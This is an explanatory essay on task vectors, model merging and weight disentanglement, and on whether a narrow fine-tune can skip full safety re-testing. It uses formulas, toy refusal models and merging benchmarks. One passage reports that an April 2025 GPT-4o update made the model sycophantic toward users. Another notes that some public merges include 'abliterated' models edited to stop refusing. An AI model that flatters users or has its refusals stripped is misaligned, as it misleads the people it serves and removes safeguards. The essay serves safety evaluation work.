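# Weight disentanglement and orthogonal task vectors as evidence that model updates have local effects

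## What does it mean for a model update to be local or composable?

A large language model computes its answers from billions of stored numbers called weights, and changing its answers usually requires changing those weights. Developers commonly do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a company fine-tunes its general-purpose assistant on a few thousand well-answered tax questions. The previous version had passed many safety tests, which checked whether it refuses dangerous requests, admits what it doesn't know, and avoids flattering its users. Running all of those tests again would take time and money, and none of the new training examples involved weapons or flattery. So the company would like to re-run only the tax tests and reuse the old safety results.

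Whether that is reasonable depends on how much of the model's behaviour a change in the weights affects. Research on model merging gives one reason for optimism. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines merging as combining the parameters of several neural networks into one model without additional training. Merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards, and merging works often enough to suggest that separate updates mostly don't interfere with each other. One might then infer that a tax update affects only the model's behaviour on tax.

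### Task vectors and safety cases

A task vector is the difference τ = θ₁ − θ₀ between a model's weights after fine-tuning (θ₁) and before it (θ₀). Each entry is the change in one weight. Many developers train a LoRA adapter instead of adjusting all the weights directly. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices alongside them. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. An adapter still has a task vector, because the product of its matrices can be added to the frozen weights. That product generally changes every entry of the weight matrix it is added to, so an adapter's small size doesn't make its update narrow.

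To compare the directions of two task vectors, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vectors with a cosine close to 0 are near-orthogonal.

On the testing side, the relevant document is the safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe as an organised case, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, and the scope specifies the system, including its training process. Fine-tuning a model on tax questions therefore changes the system that the safety case describes. The paper's illustrative example allows for a year of better prompting and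 some further training, measured against the computing power of the original training run, and requires a new safety case once the system has used up those allowances. Fine-tuning on a few thousand tax questions would fall well within them. But the allowances are meant to cover gains in capability, and a model can become less willing to refuse without becoming more capable.

The company also has to maintain the safety case after launch. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in older safety-critical industries maintain the safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. Every update then raises the question of which evidence still holds.

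One option is scoped re-testing, which repeats only the safety tests that the update could plausibly affect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, allows targeted regression testing for minor changes and reserves renewed evaluation for changes to things like core behaviour. It also lists fine-tuning among the changes that can cause a deployment claim to lapse, so someone has to decide whether a given fine-tune counts as minor. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, running a frozen suite of tests, including checks for weakened refusals, automatically at every change of model version. That suite is compact by design, so it covers much less than the full set of safety tests.

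Programmers have a solid basis for retesting only part of a program after a change, because compilers and linkers can trace which parts depend on which others, and modular design keeps many changes isolated. Model developers lack this basis. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued from experience at Google that machine learning offers no such isolation, a problem they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were describing prediction systems in which a shift in one input feature alters the use of all the rest, but the concern also applies to language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that later learning modifies the same weights that hold safety training, with no separation between "safety weights" and "capability weights".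 Anyone who wants to skip tests after a fine-tune therefore has to explain why that particular update doesn't change everything.

### Composability is not locality

That explanation could be either of two claims, which are easy to confuse. Composability means that when several updates are applied together, each has the same effect as it has alone. Locality means that a single update leaves the model's behaviour unchanged on inputs outside its intended domain. The company with the tax assistant needs locality, but merging experiments mostly measure composability.

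A toy model shows that updates can compose exactly without being local. Suppose the model reads two positive numbers, a and b, from every request, computes a refusal score, w₁a + w₂b, and refuses when the score is above zero. Both weights start at 0.25. A tax update lowers w₁ by 0.3 and a coding update lowers w₂ by 0.4. The task vectors, (−0.3, 0) and (0, −0.4), are orthogonal, and their effects on the score add up exactly for every input. But neither update is local, because each lowers the refusal score on every possible request.

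Now take a harmful request for which a and b are both 1:

| Model | Refusal score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | refuses |
| With the tax update | 0.2 | refuses |
| With the coding update | 0.1 | refuses |
| With both | −0.2 | complies |

A developer who tested this request after each update separately would have seen no change in behaviour. Each update moved the score, but a test that records only "refused" or "complied" shows a change only when the score crosses the threshold.

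Something like this may have happened to a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many minor adjustments to training independently and then combines them into one updated model. The changes in this update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. These were changes to a training process, so the case is only loosely analogous to adding task vectors. It is also unclear from OpenAI's account whether small shifts added up, as in the toy model, or the changes amplified one another. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation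 that tracked sycophancy, and someone choosing tests for an update about fresher data would probably not have thought to add one.

The gap between the two claims is visible in the formal definitions too. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, calls a collection of task vectors ε-composable if, for every task k,

Lₖ(merged model) ≤ Lₖ(model fine-tuned on task k alone) + ε

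Here Lₖ is the loss, the model's average error on data from task k, and ε is a small tolerance. The inequality does not constrain the model's behavior on inputs that belong to none of the tasks. If the tax and coding data contain no harmful requests, two updates that each stop the model from refusing anything could still satisfy it. Moayedikia acknowledges that the definition is modest, and notes that a collection of updates that do nothing also satisfies it.

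*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) defines a condition with two requirements for task arithmetic, the practice of adding and subtracting task vectors to change what a model does. On inputs from a given task, the model with all the vectors added must give the same output as the model with only that task's vector. On inputs from outside every task, it must give the same output as the original model. The second requirement is locality, and it is part of the definition of weight disentanglement, which is equivalent to the full condition. Whether real models meet both requirements has to be measured.

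Locality doesn't guarantee composability either. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example where two updates each have no effect on a score when applied alone, but together lower it from 0.5 to −0.5. This happens if the score is 0.5 − uv, and one update raises u from 0 to 1 while the other does the same to v. The updates are orthogonal because they change different weights, and even exhaustive testing of either one alone would find nothing wrong. If a company updates its assistant every month, a clean test result for the tax update on today's model may not hold after next month's update. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating an update in the configuration that the developer will deploy.

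### From merging results to skipped tests

Written out in steps, the argument for re-running only the tax tests goes like this:

1. Task vectors for different tasks are near-orthogonal.
2. Near-orthogonal task vectors interfere little with each other.
3. Safety dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests or being honest, behave like one more task.
4. So an update for another task leaves the safety dispositions intact, and the developer need not repeat their tests.

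Interference here means an unwanted effect of one update on behaviour that belongs to another update or to the original model. The argument needs the premise about safety dispositions to get from composability to locality. If refusal is a task, with its own task vector and its own set of inputs, and the tax update doesn't interfere with it, then harmful requests get the same response with the tax update as without it. The update is then local, at least on harmful requests. Without the premise, the results about pairs of tasks apply only to those tasks.

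Near-orthogonality is the easiest part to check because it requires only the weights. Researchers can compute cosines for many pairs of tasks, under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They need a baseline, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always near-orthogonal, so a tiny cosine may reflect little more than the model's size. The evidence should also include a vector for safety training, but the tax case differs from the experiments in where training starts. Merging normally combines models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, and Song and Zheng call that shared start the single most important factor in keeping the path between such models free of high-loss barriers. In the tax case, the tax training started from the safety-trained model. Researchers can still compute the angle between the two vectors, but results for vectors with a common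 origin apply only by analogy.

Testing whether near-orthogonal updates interfere little requires measuring both the angle between two updates and their effects on the model's outputs, for the same pairs. If the premise is right, pairs with smaller cosines should interfere less. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, provide an example of the output measurement. They compare a merged model's next-word probabilities with a prediction made by adding the separate effects of the two updates, and express the mismatch as a share of the merged model's total change. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this share was about six percentage points higher on code prompts when a coding update was merged with a safety update than when it was merged with a maths update. On maths prompts there was almost no difference. Researchers who report low interference therefore need to describe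 the prompts they used.

Updates can also be additive without being local. In the toy model, the effects add perfectly, so the mismatch is zero, but the tax update still lowers every refusal score, and the coding update then builds on that reduction. A study can therefore find no interaction between two updates without establishing how much each one changes behaviour that neither was meant to affect.

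Zhu and colleagues treat safety as one more task, training an adapter on a dataset of safety responses and merging it like the adapters for maths or code. This premise can be tested by checking whether refusals survive such merges about as well as arithmetic does, and whether they survive fine-tuning on harmless material. It also raises a conceptual problem, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define weight disentanglement for tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and safety inputs can overlap with those of other tasks. For example, a user who asks how to hide income from the tax office is asking a tax question and making a harmful request at once. Honesty is even harder to separate, since it applies to every tax answer the assistant gives. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists two failures that would count against the premise: a fine-tune for one task may change refusals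 outside its intended scope, and merging several adapters may erase the safety assumptions under which evaluators tested each one. How much these failures matter depends on how often they happen and how large the changes are.

The conclusion itself is open to direct test. Fine-tune a model on something narrow, run the full safety battery before and after, and compare. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, supplies a simple statistic for the comparison:

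D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome that a version of the system produces for request x, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human, and D is the share of requests for which the outcome differs between versions. If the update is local and x ranges only over requests that have nothing to do with tax, D should be zero or close to it. D does not register changes within an outcome type. If an assistant answered a question before the update and still answers it afterwards, but now with flattery, D stays the same, so *RADE* recommends also checking the content of the answers. Computing D outside the tax domain also requires running the tests that the company hoped the locality argument would make unnecessary. A developer could do this for a sample of past updates and use the results to decide which future ones may skip the full set of tests. The sample would have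 to be large enough to catch the occasional bad update, because the average D can be close to zero even if one fine-tune in fifty does serious damage.

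## What has adding and subtracting task vectors shown?

The optimism about task vectors began with image classifiers. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text labels. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, among them recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photos. They then added the eight resulting task vectors to the original weights in various combinations:

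θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

The scaling factor λ sets how far the weights move, and the researchers chose it by trying values on held-out data.

A merged model's score on each task is its accuracy divided by that of the specialist, the model fine-tuned on that task alone. A score of 100% means that merging lost no accuracy. Models built from two task vectors averaged 98.9%. The best model built from all eight averaged 91.2%, so one set of weights kept most of the accuracy of eight specialists without further training.

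Subtraction worked too. Moving the weights to θ₀ − λτ should make the model worse at the task without affecting its other abilities. For the largest CLIP model, it cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on the control task, the general photo-recognition benchmark ImageNet, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector that matched the task vector's size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but target accuracy by only about four points, so the larger drop on the target tasks came from the task vector's direction. Training the model directly to fail at the target tasks reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

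The loss on the control is small partly because researchers can lower λ until the control score is acceptable. For example, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports the lowest target accuracy a model can reach through subtraction while keeping at least 95% of its control performance.

The experiment closest to a safety application used GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The share of generated texts that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures (1.8% and 17.2). Wikipedia perplexity is a limited check on side effects, though,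 because a model could predict Wikipedia as well as before and still write quite differently about a topic such as politics.

The researchers also combined task vectors by analogy. They took a vector for judging sentiment in Amazon reviews, added a vector for Yelp text and subtracted one for Amazon text. With the resulting vector added, a small version of Google's text model T5 classified Yelp reviews with 89.9% accuracy. The Amazon sentiment vector alone gave 88.6%, and fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%.

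To understand why addition worked, they computed the cosines between the CLIP task vectors and found most of them close to zero. The largest were between tasks that share a skill, such as reading digits or classifying satellite images. They speculated that near-orthogonality lets vectors add with little interference. This is reasonable because if τ₁ and τ₂ are exactly orthogonal, then (τ₁ + τ₂) · τ₁ = ‖τ₁‖², so adding the second vector leaves the model just as far along the first task's direction as before. But it remained speculation, and in 2026 Song and Zheng still describe approximate orthogonality as an assumption of task addition. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the explanation in the model's outputs instead of the angles between its updates.

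### Removing conflicts before adding

Merging eight tasks lowers performance more than merging two, and Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced the loss to two kinds of conflict between task vectors. The first comes from redundant changes. Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly matter, and the researchers could undo all but the largest 20% of the changes with little effect on a fine-tuned model's performance. When several vectors are averaged, though, the redundant changes dilute a change that is important to one task. The second conflict is over sign. If one task vector increases a weight and another decreases it, the two changes partly cancel.

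TIES deals with these conflicts in three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes (by default the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect signs: for each weight, add up the remaining changes across tasks. The sign of the sum becomes the elected sign.
3. Average: for each weight, take the mean of the nonzero changes that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

The result, scaled by λ, is added to the original weights. Here is how it works for two tasks and a model with only three weights, where trimming keeps the two largest changes in each vector:

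| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Task B | 1 | −5 | 4 |
| Plain average | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Task A, trimmed | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Task B, trimmed | 0 | −5 | 4 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + |
| TIES result | 6 | −5 | 4 |

On weights 1 and 3, trimming removes a small change that would have diluted a large one. On weight 2 the two changes have opposite signs, and TIES keeps task B's −5 over task A's +2 because it is larger. This will hurt performance on task A if that weight mattered to it. The two original vectors are orthogonal, since 6 × 1 + 2 × (−5) + 1 × 4 = 0. Orthogonal vectors can still conflict on individual weights, because the cosine is zero whenever these products sum to zero.

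These are Yadav and colleagues' average accuracies for merges of seven language tasks (T5) and eight image tasks (CLIP), with λ tuned on validation data:

| Model | Specialists | Joint training on all tasks | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 82.8 | 83.6 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 88.1 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| CLIP, small | 90.5 | 88.9 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| CLIP, large | 94.2 | 93.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

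TIES beats plain addition in every comparison but still scores 8 to 17 points below models fine-tuned on a single task. Joint training on all the tasks comes within two points of those single-task models or slightly exceeds them, so the models have enough capacity for all the tasks, and the loss comes from merging.

The accuracy loss also grows with the number of tasks. With two tasks, task arithmetic and TIES both kept nearly all of the specialists' accuracy, while a simple average of the weights lost about 10%. As the researchers added tasks, every method declined, task arithmetic faster than TIES. Sign conflicts also became more common, and they occurred even between models fine-tuned on the same task.

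A further experiment suggests that signs account for much of the damage. The researchers merged models fine-tuned on eleven language tasks with a lightweight method, and replaced the elected signs with those from a jointly trained model. Average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, slightly above the specialist models' 71.4%. These signs wouldn't be available in practice, because getting them requires the joint training that merging is meant to avoid.

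*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, task A's vector (6, 2, 1) might become (12, 0, 2). The expected value of each change δ stays the same, because (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ. Each unit in a network sums over thousands of weights, so the random errors partly cancel. Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes in fine-tuned language models without losing the new abilities.

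DARE reduces conflict between task vectors by making them less likely to change the same weights. If two vectors each lose 90% of their entries independently, both still change a given weight only about 1% of the time. DARE also makes cosines less reliable for comparing skills. Dropping 90% of the entries and rescaling the rest makes each vector about three times longer but leaves the expected dot product unchanged, so the cosine shrinks roughly tenfold. If the abilities survive, the same two skills can have a cosine of 0.1 before DARE and 0.01 after it.

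### Merging large language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of these early experiments used small models and narrow tasks. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used larger Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned five specialist versions of each of eight base models, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, and then compared eight methods of merging them.

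Plain task arithmetic kept 87.2% of the specialists' performance on average. TIES kept 84.8% and DARE 83.1%, so their more elaborate treatment of conflicts didn't help here. The best method, which keeps only the regions of each task vector that matter most to its task, reached 89.7%. Among models without instruction tuning, the best methods recovered about 80% at 2 or 3 billion parameters and over 90% at 8 or 9 billion. Instruction-tuned models also did well, which He and colleagues attribute to the longer training their specialists share. Part of the reason may be that the score also counts whatever the base model could already do, which is a lot for an instruction-tuned model. Joint training still gave better results than merging on the five tasks, at least when the tasks didn't conflict and the data were balanced.

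*MergeBench* used specialist models made for the purpose, whereas *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used publicly available ones. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, the study took twelve fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets with six methods, and tested the results on sixteen standard benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only established method that reliably helped. Its merges of six or more models all beat the original model, and merging all twelve raised scores by about one percentage point on average. TIES gained about a tenth of a point, and two methods that change the geometry of the updates lost between two and five points.

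Hitit and colleagues combined twelve unrelated updates in one model without breaking it, but their "task arithmetic" averaged the task vectors, whereas Ilharco and colleagues summed them. The average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length has 1/√n of that length. With twelve vectors, the merged model therefore moves only 29% as far from the base as each specialist did, and each update contributes a twelfth of its original change. Yang, Shi and Liu (2026) describe the same shrinkage in *Orthogonal Model Merging*, where averaging rotations of weight matrices makes a merged model drift back toward the base. When Hitit and colleagues summed the vectors, accuracy dropped quickly as they increased λ. Their main result is therefore good evidence that small steps in many directions do little harm, but weaker evidence that twelve updates at full strength would coexist.

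Researchers often scale task vectors down even when they sum them. Yadav and colleagues give 0.4 as the recommended λ for task arithmetic when there is no validation data, which means adding only 40% of each vector, whereas a company that ships a tax update normally ships all of it.

Hitit and colleagues also merged three mathematics models with three medical models. The combined model did about as well on each subject as a merge of that subject's three models alone. This held for the 8-billion-parameter model with every merging method, and for the 4-billion-parameter model with task arithmetic and TIES. The result is evidence that clearly separate skills can share a model, although the experiment compared the combined model with other merges and not with the individual specialist models.

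The cosine similarities between the downloaded models' task vectors clustered near zero, as in the CLIP experiments. However, two vectors with an overall cosine similarity near zero could point in similar directions in some layers and in opposing directions in others.

### Updates from reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward for success. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) argues that existing methods merge the resulting task vectors poorly. It proposes RAM, which averages changes that several specialist models made to the same weight and amplifies changes that only one of them made.

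*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared merging with joint training on the same data. McClendon used LoRA adapters to train one Qwen3-8B model on the easiest tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent operates simulated apps, and another on tasks of middle difficulty. On 168 test tasks, the merged models completed 14.3% (TIES) and 15.5% (a variant of RAM), against 16.1% for joint training and 6.6% for the original model. The differences between merging and joint training could easily be due to chance. Joint training had a clearer lead on a finer measure, the average share of checks passed per task, scoring 0.54 against 0.45 and 0.46 for the merged models and 0.52 for the middle-difficulty specialist. McClendon warns against reading much into this lead, since he trained each model only once and the merged models completed more tasks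 than the specialist.

He reported the baselines needed to interpret his cosines. The two specialists' vectors had a cosine of 0.002 after one round of training and 0.103 after nine. Random adapters of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, while one specialist's vectors from two points in training had a cosine of about 0.8. So the two specialists' vectors were nearly orthogonal but far more aligned than random ones, and they became more aligned with training. Where both specialists had changed a weight, the signs of their changes agreed 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

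The scores by difficulty level are harder to reconcile with the argument that a small cosine means two updates affect different behaviour. The original model completed 15.8% of the easy tasks. Training on easy tasks raised this to 31.6%, and training on middle-difficulty tasks raised it to 29.8%. With 57 easy tasks and one training run per model, the exact figures could easily shift, but two updates at an angle of roughly 84 degrees raised the score on the same tasks by almost the same amount.

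### Effects outside the merged tasks

Nearly all of the scores above are for tasks whose own vectors went into the merge. They show whether several updates can be combined in one model, usually at reduced strength. A few experiments also tested skills that none of the updates were trained for, and in those tests the updates look much less local.

The clearest direct measurement of how one ordinary update affects performance elsewhere comes from the original CLIP experiments, before any merging. Fine-tuning the smallest of three CLIP models on a single narrow task lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 48.2%, averaged over the eight tasks. The middle model lost ten points and the largest about three. Ilharco and colleagues included these figures only as a comparison for subtraction. The smaller drop in the largest model is encouraging, since the models that companies deploy today are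 far larger.

Some of the changes are improvements. Yadav and colleagues tested their merged T5 models on six language tasks that were not used in fine-tuning. For T5-large, average accuracy rose from 27.6% to 40.4% with TIES. They present this as better generalisation, which is useful to someone who wants a capable model, but local updates would have left the score at 27.6%. Merging research generally counts gains on other tasks as a success, so a method can score better by being less local.

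*MergeBench* tested merged models on skills they had not been trained on, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Models merged by task arithmetic kept 88.3% of the base model's performance on these skills on average, and those merged by TIES kept 91.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama without instruction tuning, task arithmetic kept only 68.5%. Joint training often led to more forgetting. Merges with smaller scaling factors led to less, because they stayed closer to the original weights. Hitit and colleagues also found losses in the individual models they downloaded. Only a quarter matched or beat their base model across the sixteen benchmarks, and the average model scored 1.1 points lower.

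A one-point drop on general benchmarks would not worry most developers. The sixteen benchmarks measured how well the merged models answered science and common-sense questions, but none tested whether the models would still refuse dangerous requests. Each of the four collections contained at least one "abliterated" model, edited to stop it refusing requests. Those edits went into many of the merges, including every merge of all twelve models.

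## What is weight disentanglement, and does it imply locality?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues introduced weight disentanglement to explain why task arithmetic works. It is a condition on the model's output for each individual input. This is stricter than matching benchmark scores, which can't establish that an update is local because two models can get the same score with different answers and no benchmark covers every kind of request. In its full form, weight disentanglement implies that every update is local, but almost all the evidence that real models have it comes from inputs that belong to the tasks themselves.

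### The definition

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. Each task t has a task vector τₜ and a support Dₜ, which is the set of inputs that belong to the task. No input may belong to two supports. The model has the task arithmetic property if, for all scaling factors α₁, α₂, … within some range,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in no support

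Under the own-task requirement (the upper line), only the tax vector may affect the model's answer to a tax question. Under the elsewhere requirement (the lower line), the model must give its original answer to requests outside every task.

Together, the own-task and elsewhere requirements entail locality. Suppose every scaling factor except the one for tax is zero, so that the model has only the tax update. Under the own-task requirement, only the coding vector can affect the output on a coding question, and that vector is multiplied by zero, so the output is the same as the original model's. Under the elsewhere requirement, the output is also unchanged on any request outside every task's support. The tax update therefore changes only the answers to tax questions.

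Weight disentanglement expresses this as a sum:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + …

Each gₜ is localized, meaning it is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero inside every Dₜ. So only one term can be nonzero for any given input. For a tax question, that is the tax term, which depends only on the tax vector. The functions don't have to be linear in the weights. They don't have to be accurate either, so an update that makes every tax answer wrong can still be perfectly disentangled.

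Here is a toy model that meets only half of the definition. It gives each request a willingness score and complies when the score is above zero:

score = w₁ × money + w₂ × software − 3 × harm

Each of the three features is 1 if it applies to the request and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 1. The tax update adds 2 to w₁, and the coding update adds 2 to w₂. The supports are ordinary tax questions, which are about money, and ordinary coding questions, which are about software. A request for a program that steals from bank accounts is about both money and software but belongs to neither support.

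| Request | Original | Tax update | Coding update | Both | Both, if disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding question | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Theft program | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Each task vector has exactly its intended effect on tax and coding questions, but either one alone also makes the model comply with the theft request, which it would otherwise refuse.

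To measure how far a real model falls short, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the disentanglement error. For two tasks and a classifier it is

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Pr over D₁ [f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂)] + Pr over D₂ [f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂)]

If adding the coding vector changes 3% of the answers to tax questions, and adding the tax vector changes 5% of the answers to coding questions, the error is 0.08. In the toy model, the error is zero for every choice of scaling factors because the calculation doesn't include the theft request.

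The researchers computed ξ for pairs of image tasks on ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three CLIP models, with 2,048 test images per dataset and scaling factors from −3 to 3. The error was very low near the original weights and rose once the factors exceeded 1. The low error is partly automatic, because very small updates barely change a model's outputs, and at α₁ = α₂ = 0 the error is zero for any model. But the pattern fits the common practice of scaling task vectors down before adding them.

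Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) tested task vectors without that scaling in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*. When they added all eight task vectors to ViT-B/32 at full strength, average accuracy on the eight tasks was 32.0%. The model had scored 48.4% before any fine-tuning, so the combined updates made it worse even though each had helped on its own task. With the best scaling factor, it reached 73.5%. The largest model, ViT-L/14, scored 65.0% before fine-tuning, 45.3% with the vectors added at full strength, and 84.5% with scaling.

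### The linear approximation

One explanation for disentanglement starts from the size of the updates. Fine-tuning often moves the weights only slightly, and for small moves a first-order Taylor expansion may describe the model well:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output on x changes as each weight changes. In the linear approximation, the effects of several task vectors add up, and the own-task requirement becomes τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x in D₁ and τ₁ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x in D₂. But the approximation leaves out interactions between updates. For the score 0.5 − uv, where two updates were harmless alone and damaging together, the gradient at u = v = 0 is zero, so the approximation predicts no change, while the real score falls by 1 when both are applied.

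The neural tangent kernel describes how training spreads from one input to another in the linear approximation. It is the dot product of two gradients:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

A training step on example x′ moves the weights along the gradient for x′, so it shifts the output on x in proportion to k(x, x′). After fine-tuning on examples x₁ to xₙ, the linearized model's output is

f(x; θ₀) + β₁k(x₁, x) + … + βₙk(xₙ, x)

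where training determines the coefficients β. If the kernel between x and every training example is zero, the update can't change the output on x. In the toy model, where only w₁ and w₂ change, the kernel between a tax question and a coding question is 0. Between a tax question and the theft request it is 1, the same as between two tax questions. Training on tax questions therefore moves the score for the theft request just as much as it moves the scores for tax questions.

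Everything the linearized model learns is a combination of its kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that tasks won't interfere if each one uses only eigenfunctions that are zero outside its support. Such localized eigenfunctions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, because eigenfunctions that extend beyond a task's support can cancel each other outside it.

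The researchers looked for localization in ViT-B/32, using 200 training images from each dataset. The eigenfunctions that mattered to a satellite-photo task were much stronger on satellite photos than on car photos, which served as the control. Localization was considerably weaker in a randomly initialized network. For some simple untrained networks and data, theory rules it out. For example, if the inputs lie evenly on a ring, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, which spread over the whole ring.

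### Why linearity isn't the whole explanation

Earlier work proposed that task arithmetic succeeds because fine-tuning stays within the range where the linear approximation holds. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this with post-hoc linearization, in which they fine-tuned CLIP models normally and then inserted the resulting task vectors into the linear approximation. If the hypothesis were right, accuracy would barely change. Instead, accuracy on single tasks dropped considerably for all three model sizes, and so did the accuracy of merged models.

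They then tried linearized fine-tuning, which trains the linear approximation itself, so that the task vectors are fitted to the model they will be applied to. The table gives average results over the eight image tasks, with normalized accuracy (the share of the specialists' accuracy that the merged model keeps) in brackets. Higher is better for addition, and lower is better for subtraction.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
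|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Addition, ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
| Addition, post-hoc linearization | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
| Addition, linearized fine-tuning | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |
| Subtraction, ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Subtraction, post-hoc linearization | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
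| Subtraction, linearized fine-tuning | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

Post-hoc linearization lowers absolute accuracy but raises normalized accuracy. Dividing absolute by normalized accuracy suggests that the ViT-B/32 specialists averaged about 93% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 70% after post-hoc linearization. The linearized updates interfere less with each other, but the specialists also have less accuracy to lose. Linearized fine-tuning recovers most of the specialists' lost accuracy and keeps the lower interference, so it beats ordinary fine-tuning on both absolute and normalized accuracy.

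Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the ViT-B/32 comparison in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* and again found that linearized fine-tuning did better, with 74.7% accuracy (85.3% normalized) against 70.3% (77.6%) for ordinary fine-tuning. Porrello and colleagues also found that linearized fine-tuning does much better when task vectors are added at full strength, with 76.7% accuracy against 32.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

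Ordinary task arithmetic relies partly on nonlinear behaviour, while linear models come closer to meeting the definition of disentanglement. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore treat disentanglement as the basic condition for task arithmetic, and linearity as one way to increase disentanglement.

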